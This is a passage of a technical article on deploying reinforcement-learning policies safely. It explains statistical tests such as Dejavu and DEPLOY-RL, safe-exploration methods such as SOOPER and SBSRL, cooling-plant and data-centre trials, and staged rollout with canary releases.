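reweighted harm = w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the harm at each step, and wₜ is the importance weight for all the actions up to step t. In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess capped these weights at about 2.7.

The calculation in step 4 resembles a gambler's account. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, on every recorded run, that the reweighted harm will be below some value m. With harm scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the account changes like this:

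new capital = old capital × [1 + λ × (m − harm)]

λ sets the size of the bet. If m is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, a run without harm adds 5% to the capital, and a run with the maximum harm removes 45%. If the candidate's true average harm is 0.1 or more, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An account that reaches $20 is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the average is below 0.1. This takes 62 runs if none of them does any harm, and each run with the maximum harm cancels out about 12 harmless ones. The program repeats the calculation for other values of m, and the upper bound is the highest value that it has not yet ruled out.

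Many ordinary tests are valid only if engineers choose the number of records in advance. If they check such a test every day and stop at the first good result, a bad candidate gets a new chance to pass each day. The gambler's 1-in-20 limit covers all of those checks together, so engineers can check daily and stop as soon as a candidate passes.

The simulator's quality doesn't affect the guarantee, because none of the evidence comes from the simulator. But a poor simulator tends to produce candidates that fail the test or need more records to pass it. When the reweighted harm varies a lot between runs, a candidate whose harm is half as far below the limit needs about four times as many records.

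### Dividing the error allowance over endless updates

A company may test a new policy every week for years. Thomas and colleagues also described a version of their method that repeats the test, and they wrote that the chance of approving at least one bad policy would never exceed twice the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017) corrected this in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The correct limit is the error rate multiplied by the number of tests, so at a 5% error rate it reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer provides any guarantee.

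Dejavu fixes the total instead. In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5% chance of ever promoting an unsafe policy, and another 2.5% for the possibility that the original baseline was unsafe. They divided the 7.5% so that each update has a smaller share than the last:

share for update k = 7.5% ÷ [k × (k + 1)]

An update here includes every attempt until a candidate passes. However many updates follow, the shares never add up to more than 7.5%.

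| Update | Total risk so far at 5% per test | Share under the shrinking scheme | Total risk so far under the shrinking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5% | 3.75% | Up to 3.75% |
| 2 | Up to 10% | 1.25% | Up to 5% |
| 10 | Up to 50% | 0.07% | Up to 6.8% |
| 20 | Up to 100% | 0.02% | Up to 7.1% |
| 100 | Up to 100% | 0.0007% | Up to 7.4% |

A smaller share makes the test stricter, but the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ share. Other things being equal, the hundredth update would need about 3.6 times as many records as the first.

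Dejavu takes this scheme from *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019), which was motivated by projects such as a study of 20,000 mouse strains, where new hypotheses keep arriving for years. It also adapts the paper's recycling method, in which the error rate of a test carries over to the next one when a candidate passes. The overall limit still holds because promoting a safe policy uses up none of the allowance, while promoting an unsafe one means the guarantee has already failed, and further unsafe promotions cannot make it fail again.

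During a long run of promotions, the error rate for each test settles at about 4.8% instead of shrinking towards zero. Tian and Ramdas found that recycling helped very little when real effects were scattered randomly among the tests, and much more when they clustered at the start. By the same logic, Dejavu should benefit most when good candidates come one after another.

Repeated approvals can also make a system gradually worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules that let a new version be slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. If each of ten successive updates misses one more cancer per hundred than the version before it, each change looks small, but the final version misses ten more per hundred than the original. In their simulations, this "bio-creep" regularly occurred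 under simple approval rules. Rules that limited wrong approvals across all updates controlled it and still allowed most of the useful changes.

Dejavu compares every candidate policy with the same fixed limit on average harm, so a series of small steps cannot exceed that limit unless a test wrongly passes a candidate. Harm can still rise if the original baseline was well below the limit. The test also does not account for reward, so a promoted policy may be safe but do its job worse than the policy it replaced.

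### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three tasks. A running robot gained reward for speed but did harm above 3.21 metres per second, a second robot had to reach targets without entering any of 16 hazard areas, and a character had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The "live" environments were also simulations, with different settings from those used for training. For example, the live robots' motors were 10 to 30% stronger. They ran each of four methods 20 times per task, with different random seeds.

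| Method | Where it trains candidates | Test before going live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, a standard method for learning under a cost limit | In the live environment | None | Highest reward, but often over the limit |
| SPiDR | In varied simulators, with a penalty where they disagree | None | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | On the baseline's live records | A separate error rate for each test | Safe, with hardly any improvement |
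| Dejavu | In one simulator | One error allowance for all updates | Safe, with the most reward of the three safe methods |

SPiDR needed more live testing than the table suggests. It used no live data in the comparison itself, but Tangri and Calliess first had to tune the strength of its penalty for each task by trying several values in the live environment and seeing which ones led to unsafe policies. On a real machine, that would have meant running unsafe policies. Dejavu did not need this tuning.

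Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10% limit on their own. Even if none of them produced an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The guarantee depends mainly on the proof, so it matters whether a real system would meet the proof's conditions.

Dejavu also needs a lot of data, which Tangri and Calliess call its main limitation. On the running task, even a candidate that never broke the speed limit would need an average of at least 425 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. Across all its updates on this task, the method used 9.6 million live steps, which one of Luo and colleagues' cooling plants would take about 87 years to produce.

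### Searching for failures in a digital twin

An engineer who can't wait for so many live records could run the test in a digital twin. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this for industrial plants. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that lists the conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure (5% in the experiments), the error rate allowed for the approval process (10%) and the fallback controller.

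Each simulated test adds some combination of problems, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. A policy may cope with noisy sensors or slow valves but fail when both occur together. A boundary separates the safe combinations from the unsafe ones, and tests far from it reveal little. DEPLOY-RL therefore chooses each new test by adding three scores for how close the conditions are to the estimated boundary, how uncertain the estimate is there, and how likely the conditions are under the contract. It needed about 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 for the next most efficient method.

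A neural network then turns the results into a predicted risk. To find out how far such predictions can be trusted, Jang and colleagues applied the network to 500 other policies and checked each one in fresh simulations. From its errors they calculated a safety margin, which is the same for every new policy. The decision rule has three possible answers:

- **Deploy** if the predicted risk plus the margin is 5% or less.
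- **Refuse** if the predicted risk alone is above 5%.
- **Abstain** in all other cases, and leave the plant to the fallback.

For example, with a margin of 2 percentage points, the rule would deploy policies with a predicted risk of up to 3%, refuse those above 5% and abstain in between. If the network often underestimated risk, the margin would grow until the rule could not deploy anything.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a digital twin of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. In the main comparison, an average of 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. It gave a definite answer, either approval or refusal, for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for the competing method. In a second comparison, where every method gave a definite answer for 85% of policies, the gap was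 smaller: 4.8% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for the closest competing method.

The option to abstain contributed more than any other part of the method. The rate of wrong approvals was 16.4% without it, 12.0% without the targeted search and 8.2% without the weighting by the contract. But abstaining helps only if the fallback is safer than the candidate. In the main comparison, a conventional controller of the same type as the fallback had a failure rate of 11.2%, although the actual fallback stays further from the plant's limits.

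### The conditions behind each guarantee

Because Dejavu reweights records, it can judge a candidate only on actions that the baseline has tried. That rules out a baseline like the rule-based controller at Darmstadt, which always takes the same action in the same situation. The candidate must also stay close to the baseline. In the earlier discount example, a single discount has a weight of 3, which is already above Dejavu's cap.

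In Dejavu, a weight above the cap is a serious problem because capping it lowers the estimate of a candidate's harm. The 2015 method also capped large values, but this lowered the estimate of a candidate's return, which was the cautious direction. Dejavu also underestimates harm when the baseline never took an action, because the missing harm counts as zero. The proof avoids this underestimation by assuming that no weight ever exceeds the cap.

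The experiments did not fully meet that assumption, because capping left an average of 80% of the total weight on the running task, 92% on the hazard task and 98% on the frozen lake. The proof therefore does not strictly cover those runs, even though the policies stayed safe. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking whether the records cover enough actions before training a policy on them, and certifying the policy only afterwards. Such a check could also show when Dejavu's estimates are unreliable.

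Conditions on the live system must also stay fixed, and every recorded run must be an independent sample from the same starting conditions. The simulated live environments met these requirements by design, but a cooling plant with drifting sensors or a company whose customers change their habits does not. Thomas and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2015 and noted that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because conditions change.

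Engineers also must not use the current baseline's live records, or even the result of a failed test, to train or choose the next candidate. Otherwise, the candidate might suit the peculiarities of the same records later used to judge it. This conflicts with the way engineers normally improve simulators, because corrections that rely on those records have to wait until after the next promotion.

DEPLOY-RL doesn't need the baseline to have tried anything, but it depends on the digital twin. If the twin leaves out a cause of failure, searching the twin can't reveal it. Even a change in how often known problems occur weakens the method. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the rate of wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. When they differed by 30%, it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend also checking the twin against the real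 plant and running the candidate in shadow mode.

New policies must also resemble the 500 used to set the safety margin, which came from 18 combinations of training settings with different random seeds. The guarantee no longer applies if engineers switch to a new training method or submit only the best-looking of 50 candidates.

The method guarantees that at most 10% of all tested policies will be both deployed and unsafe. If it tests 100 policies and deploys 20, ten of those 20 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. In the experiments, 4.4% of deployed policies were unsafe, which is much better than the guarantee requires.

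The guarantee is also an average over many policies, but a plant manager has to decide about one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes the same objection to guarantees that average over many sites. A good average across hospitals could hide a failure at one of them, so each hospital needs a limit that holds for its own patients at every moment.

### Why a limit on average harm allows a rare disaster

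Suppose a hospital limits average harm to one point per patient. One dosing policy causes every patient a mild side effect worth one point. Another harms only one patient in 1,000, but that patient suffers 1,000 points of harm. Both policies meet the limit because their average harm is the same. Dejavu's guarantee doesn't distinguish between them either, because it concerns expected harm. The hospital could give deaths a much higher score, but it would then need far more evidence to show that a policy meets the limit.

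An engineer using Dejavu's method would need about 60,000 runs without a disaster to show, with a 5% error rate, that disasters happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Reweighting would increase the number of runs needed.

DEPLOY-RL partly accounts for extreme outcomes, because its safety score gives the worst results a 30% weight. However, its contract allows failure in up to 5% of conditions. Jang and colleagues suggest checking each policy in at least 500 simulated scenarios, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500.

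*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) measured this problem in software that decides who may use a computer system. The statistical gate met its target of wrongly granting no more than 5% of the requests it should refuse, but it still granted 4.58% of the requests that the rules forbid absolutely. Even at the strictest of six settings, the gate granted 0.37% of those requests. The paper therefore places a fixed rule after the gate to block forbidden requests even if the gate grants them.

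## Keeping a system within limits while it learns live

A policy that learns on the live system keeps changing, unlike the fixed policies that Dejavu and DEPLOY-RL evaluate. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their cooling program every day, so they could not have tested each version for weeks before using it. The limits therefore have to hold for every policy that runs, including early ones that have learned very little.

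### Counting harm separately from reward

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL task: its states, actions and rewards, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The constrained version adds a second score, called the cost, which counts harm. The aim is to

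maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over a run, J_c(π) is its expected total harm, and d is the cost limit.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 deliveries per shift and has 20 collisions if it drives fast, but makes 60 deliveries and has two collisions if it drives carefully. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer would have to guess how large a penalty to subtract for each collision. If each delivery earns one point and each collision loses one, fast driving scores higher, 80 to 58. If each collision loses three points, careful driving scores higher, 54 to 40. In a constrained problem, the engineer sets the limit, such as two collisions per shift, and the program finds the penalty.

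This fine is the penalty multiplier, λ. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, write the quantity to maximise as

J_r(π) − λ × [J_c(π) − d]

The program raises λ while the measured harm is above the limit and lowers it when the harm is below.

This method breaks the limit during training because λ rises only after the limit has been broken. Suppose the robot's fine starts at zero and rises by half a delivery after each shift with too many collisions. The robot will drive fast for five shifts, until the fine reaches 2.5 deliveries, and will have 100 collisions when the limit allowed ten. This robot already knows how to drive both ways, but the methods that Mani and colleagues study start with a random policy, which also does harm while it learns the basics.

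The theory behind multiplier methods doesn't rule this out. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that their guarantees typically cover only average violations. A robot that alternates between four collisions in one shift and none in the next meets an average limit of two per shift, even though it has more than two every other shift. Safe exploration is stricter because every intermediate policy must be safe, not only the final one, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains. The simulated Mars rover showed that checking only the next step isn't enough either. A robot two metres from a shelf may already need three metres to stop.

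Many researchers measure harm during learning with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and running into clutter counts as harm. Researchers compare methods by average reward, average harm per run and average harm over all of training. The last measure matters because two methods can end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of collisions.

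In OpenAI's first tests, multiplier methods did better than CPO, a method that tries to keep every update within the limit. This contradicted an earlier result. The new finding is more believable because Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's creators, was also the first author of the paper that introduced CPO. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) predicted that training would move from simulators to the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with AI, are hard to simulate.

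SHAPO reduces harm during training by making each update as if the policy were slightly worse than it appears, which gives more weight to rare unsafe actions. On Safety Gym and other simulated tasks, it improved both safety and reward over existing methods. But it still learns what is unsafe partly by taking unsafe actions, so it makes failures rarer without ruling them out.

### How SOOPER decides when to hand over control

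To stay within the limit from the first run, a system needs a policy that is safe before it starts learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method called SOOPER that starts with such a policy and returns to it whenever a new action looks too risky. It works as follows:

1. Obtain a cautious policy, called the prior, from a simulator or past records. It has to stay within the cost limit but may do the task badly.
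2. Train several neural networks to predict what each action will do. Where their predictions differ, treat the outcome as uncertain.
3. Before each action, estimate how much harm would follow if the system took that action and the prior controlled everything afterwards. Add a penalty for uncertainty, so that the estimate covers the worst plausible case.
4. Add this estimate to the harm already done in the run. If the total is below the limit, take the action. Otherwise, take the prior's action.
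5. After the run, retrain the networks on the new data and use them to improve the learned policy.

The rule in step 4 is to take the new action only if

harm so far + γᵗ × worst plausible future harm < d

where t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount factor, which SOOPER also applies to the harm so far.

Suppose a small race car has a limit of 10 units of harm and has already caused 4. The learned policy would cut close to an obstacle, and the worst plausible future harm is estimated at 7 units. Leaving out discounting, the total is 11, so the prior takes over and steers around the obstacle. A few runs later, the networks have more data about that part of the track and their predictions differ less. The estimate falls to 5 and the total to 9, so the car may take the shortcut.

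The estimate in step 3 assumes the prior takes over immediately after the action, so the rule checks whether a safe way out would remain. This is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a system must always be able to get home. The learned policy can enter places the prior would avoid, as long as the prior could get the system out again without doing too much harm.

The learned policy practises in the neural networks' model. A practice run ends as soon as the rule would hand over to the prior, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover when it could safely earn more on its own. Without these early endings, SOOPER did not reach the best safe performance on two tasks, because the policy had no information about when it was triggering the prior. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting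 places where the networks' predictions differ, which makes its exploration optimistic even though SOOPER remains pessimistic about harm.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every policy SOOPER runs stays within the safety limit with high probability, and that SOOPER's regret is sublinear. Some earlier safe methods started with a phase that ignored reward, and their guarantees allowed arbitrarily poor performance until that phase ended.

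### SOOPER's results

In the main experiments, the live environment was itself a simulation, and the priors came from simulators with different physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and did at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within it. On another task, it learned from small greyscale images instead of exact measurements. It also tolerated random disturbances of up to 0.25 in actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the proof does not cover such disturbances.

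The team then ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a target behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept average harm within the limit throughout learning.

In a later project with the same car, described in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured harm as the energy the car lost in collisions and set a limit that still allowed light contact with the tyres. That limit is sensible for a small car, but if a single contact could injure someone, the engineers would need a much lower one, and the prior would have to meet it before learning could begin. SOOPER's guarantee, like Dejavu's, covers only expected harm.

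### Where the safe policy comes from

SOOPER's most important assumption is that its prior policy meets the cost limit in every version of the environment that is plausible before live learning begins. Vignola and colleagues make a similar assumption and write that without prior knowledge "no policy can be certified as safe", which is the same difficulty as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

SOOPER therefore depends on someone first producing a sound prior. If the prior comes from a simulator, the simulator may not match the real system, and if it comes from past records, they may omit something important. Wendl and colleagues point to SPiDR as one way to train a cautious policy in simulation. An engineer could also test the prior with a method like Dejavu, but that requires a baseline that already runs safely.

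A machine that can stop when in danger may not need a trained prior to stay within its limits. In one test, Wendl and colleagues used a hand-written policy that braked whenever the robot was in danger. The robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than with a trained prior, which could also show it roughly where to go. When the learned policy started from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 runs, whichever backup policy was used.

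In medicine, the natural prior is current practice, which already does some harm. If current practice seriously harms 3% of patients, it can't serve as the prior for a hospital that sets a limit of 2%. The hospital would have to raise its limit to at least 3% or find a safer treatment by other means.

The guarantee also holds only if the system's true behaviour lies within the networks' uncertainty range, so SOOPER, like SPiDR, is vulnerable to effects that every model misses. SOOPER needs a reset after each run, which isn't possible in a factory or a cooling plant. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

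### Checking the whole policy before each run

SOOPER can revise its decisions during a run, whereas SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, checks the whole policy beforehand. It draws a set of plausible models of the system and looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within the limit in all of them. Unlike domain randomisation, SBSRL would reject a policy that crashes in one model out of 30, if the crash exceeded the limit.

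SBSRL also requires each run to visit enough uncertain situations to provide a minimum amount of new information. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, SBSRL uses it unchanged. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration stops.

Vignola and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs of SBSRL on each. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout and earned more reward than the safe methods in the comparison, including SOOPER. Four of the researchers worked on both methods, so a comparison by an outside team would be useful. On the real car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy over 75 runs and stayed within the limit in all three repetitions. A version that used the average of the networks' harm estimates, instead of each estimate separately, did more harm during training.

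The theoretical guarantee was proved for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The car used five neural networks instead, and Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic that the guarantee does not cover.

The car also needed 25,000 recorded steps from a safe policy before it could start learning live. At 60 steps a second, that takes about seven minutes. A cooling plant that records one step every five minutes would need about 87 days.

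Safe learning may also never find the best policy. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that the system can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a plant runs well at low and high water flow but overheats in between, and high flow uses less energy. A system that starts at low flow and changes its policy in small safe steps will never reach high flow. An engineer who understood the plant could switch it directly from low flow to high.

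### Limits that engineers write by hand

SOOPER and SBSRL use data to estimate where the danger lies. Engineers who run cooling plants rely mostly on simpler safeguards they write by hand. The examples below come from the building trials of Luo and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | The target temperature for chilled water must stay between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) | A series of permitted actions can still do harm |
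| Rate limits | A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours | They also slow down corrections |
| Rule-based fallback | The old controller takes over if the program breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount | It may act too late, and it is only as safe as the old controller |
| Operator override | Staff can switch the program off at any time | Someone has to notice the problem |

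These safeguards are easier to check than a neural network's estimate of future harm, and a fixed limit on actions holds even if the learned part of the system is completely wrong. Like SOOPER, they can overrule the learned policy, but the main difference is when they do so. A fallback like the one in the table, or the one at the Darmstadt factory, takes over only after a measurement has left its permitted range, while SOOPER tries to hand control to the prior early enough for it to keep harm within the limit.

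Correcting actions can also work better than penalising them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling system that first learned to imitate an existing controller and then had its actions corrected before they were carried out. It broke temperature limits far less often than a system with a penalty built into the reward, and still saved a substantial amount of power.

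### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, which operators applied by hand. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the work across more machines, but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that controlled the cooling directly.

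Every five minutes, the program collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It removed any action with too much uncertainty, checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and sent the best one to the data centre. The local control system then checked that action against its own limits. If the program broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators could switch to the old rules at any time.

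Google also deliberately kept the program within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings. The cooling system was 12% more efficient than before at launch, and about 30% more efficient after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. However, they compared the program with the system's past performance, not with another controller running over the same period, so changes in weather or equipment might explain part of the improvement.

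*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics said Google's earlier figure for the recommendation system, a 40% cut in cooling energy, lacked peer review and reproducibility. The same paper reports a better-documented result from Google's data centres, a 17.9% reduction in cost with model-predictive control, which uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a model-predictive controller that learned its model from random but safe changes to the cooling of a server floor. Live experiments within limits can therefore be useful for simpler methods too.

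Researchers disagree about whether the 2018 system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind and Google, write that the core RL algorithm in their building trials was similar to the data-centre algorithm. This supports calling the 2018 system RL, but the public account of it is too brief to settle the question.

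### Two buildings that learned live

The building trials that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 are better evidence, because the paper describes the learning method and the evaluation in detail. The program explored on 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day of control. The limits applied to these exploratory decisions too, with an extra margin where the predictions were uncertain.

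This exploration provided data that the old controller's records lacked. The old controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied many of its settings, so the actions had little effect on the energy use that early versions of the neural networks predicted. The team eventually trained the networks only on data from the program's own control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The trials were too short to measure how much this helped.

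Before using a newly trained network, the team compared its predictions with a few dozen relationships that experts knew to be true. For example, running too many chillers when little cooling is needed wastes energy. A network could have a low average prediction error and still get such relationships wrong, so the team relied mainly on this test when deciding whether to deploy it.

Writing the limits on actions and measurements took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule exactly. Some rules contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The team found these errors because the program stopped or failed to take actions that the old controller would have taken. A missing rule would be harder to find, because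 the program would keep running until something went wrong.

Staying within a limit also depends on an accurate sensor. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the main pipe at the limit. If the main thermometer had been reading 2°F too low, the same strategy would have put the water over the limit while the readings looked normal.

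The old controller ran each building by default. The program could take over only after an operator turned on a switch, and the old controller took back over if the program broke a limit by too much or could not find a permitted action. The research team and Trane, the company that provided the building-management system, could each turn the program off. The program then could not resume control until someone at Trane turned the switch on again.

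The two controllers ran on alternate days, so the team discarded the first two hours after each switch. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found savings of 9% and 13%. The program kept measurements within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

A full year could give a different result, because the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and when demand was high, since equipment near its maximum output leaves less room for improvement. But the engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the program might save more in an average building. The economics survey describes the work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

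### Cooling systems since then

Later data-centre projects have moved the learning away from the live system. Meta (2022) explained that experiments on a running data centre are risky because one miscalculation could cause problems such as a power loss. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that learned in a physics-based simulation of the building, starting from recorded conditions. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy controlled only the airflow target, while the existing system handled temperature and humidity. Over the next few years, it reduced fan energy by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their permitted range, and in 2024 it was extending the method to its other data centres.

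Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past records because they considered a simulator too expensive to build accurately and live training nearly impossible. They built known physical relationships into the model to make better use of the limited data. The policy controlled the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without breaking any limits. Because breaking a limit was unacceptable in the data centre, the team ran its wider comparison of methods in a small test room with 22 servers.

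| System | How the policy learned | What it controlled | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | From operating data that grew while it ran | Data-centre cooling | About 30% better cooling efficiency than before |
| Two buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Live, exploring on 5% of decisions | 12 chiller-plant settings | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Meta pilot | In a simulator | One airflow target | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |
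| Commercial data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | From past records | Fans and valves of the air-cooling units | 14 to 21% less cooling energy |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a learned policy can save energy in a working data centre without exploring there. Neither of these two later projects made the shift towards live training that Ray and colleagues expected in 2019.

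The cost of failure explains part of this difference. The building managers tolerated small violations of the limits on measurements, which might make some rooms slightly too warm, while an overheated data centre could disrupt services for many customers. The availability of other sources of data also mattered. Meta had a good enough simulator, and Zhan and colleagues found a way to use limited records. Luo and colleagues explored live partly because they had no accurate simulator and found the old controller's records too uniform to learn from.

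## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

A policy that has passed a statistical test may still be bad, because the test's guarantee depends on conditions that real systems often break. Engineers therefore usually release a new policy in stages, monitor the results, and roll back to the previous version if they find a fault.

Total loss is roughly loss per case × cases per day × days until someone notices. Staged rollout lowers the number of cases per day, and monitoring and rollback lower the number of days, but none of them lowers the loss per case.

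| Stage | Who bears the risk | What engineers can learn | Usual reason to stop | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nobody, because the baseline still acts | Software errors, speed, where the two policies disagree | The candidate proposes actions that break a limit | How people or equipment would have responded |
| Canary release | A small share of cases, such as 1% | Real responses and frequent faults | Worse results than in the baseline's cases | Rare faults, slow harm, effects of scale |
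| Wider release | More people, places or conditions | Rarer faults, and differences between places | A fault in one group or place | Conditions not yet included, slow harm |
| Full release | Everyone | Effects that appear only when everyone has the policy | A serious incident, or results that drift from the past | How the baseline would have done over the same period |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate receives the same live information as the baseline and records what it would do, but only the baseline's choices take effect. The discount company could run a candidate this way for a month to find out whether the software crashes on incomplete customer records, whether it responds in time, and how often its choices differ from the baseline's. Staff could review a sample of the cases where they differ. If the candidate kept proposing large discounts for customers who never pay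 their bills, the company could stop there, having used only computing and staff time.

However, the company would not find out how customers respond to the candidate's choices when they differ from the baseline's. If the two policies agree on 95% of customers, any difference in performance comes from the other 5%, and for those customers the company sees only what happened after the baseline's choice. Off-policy evaluation can estimate some of the missing results, but only if the baseline sometimes chooses at random. In the AI Clinician's shadow study, doctors could also judge whether its advice looked safe, but could not see whether patients would have done better on it.

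A related difficulty arises in training language models by trial and error. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to decide where extra practice runs are worthwhile. The method begins with a "shadow phase", but a simple rule still carries out extra runs during it, because the program can learn the value of an option only after that option has been tried.

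Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. A driving program might drift five centimetres to the left every second without correcting itself. While a person drives, the car stays in the middle of the lane, so the program's proposal is never more than five centimetres off. If the program were driving, the car would be a metre off after 20 seconds. Shadow mode has the same problem with repeated decisions about a customer. If the candidate policy disagrees with the current one on 5% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, only 36% of 20-decision histories match what the candidate would have done throughout.

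### Canary releases

A canary release, named after the birds that warned miners of gas, gives the candidate a small share of real cases before it gets the rest. Engineers ideally pick these cases at random so that they can compare the results fairly with the baseline's. Volunteers or employees are easier to recruit, but they may be more forgiving than ordinary customers. A single cooling plant can't be split into two groups, so Luo and colleagues alternated days between their program and the old controller.

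A canary has to be large enough for a fault to appear. If a fault strikes each decision with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is:

chance of a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a company that makes 100,000 decisions a day and gives 1,000 of them to the candidate.

| The fault strikes one decision in | Chance of a failure in one day of the canary | Days for a 95% chance | Failures per day at full release |
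|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Less than 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 300 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 (about eight years) | One every ten days |

These figures assume that someone recognises each failure. If staff recognise only one in ten, the waiting times are ten times as long.

How much harm a canary prevents depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a failure takes five days to come to light, perhaps because the customer has to complain first. In that time, a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 causes about 500 failures at full release but only about five in the canary. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a month-long canary, so it will probably reach full release undetected. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the canary therefore mostly delays the catastrophe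 rather than preventing it.

Many bad outcomes also occur under the baseline, so engineers have to check whether they become more frequent under the candidate. If 1% of customers complain under the baseline and 1.2% under the candidate, the company needs about 21,000 canary cases, or three weeks of canary traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard 5% test. At full release, the increase would mean 200 extra complaints a day.

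### What a clean record proves

A canary without any failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians ask which rate would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The rule assumes that the decisions are independent and that neither the policy nor the conditions change.

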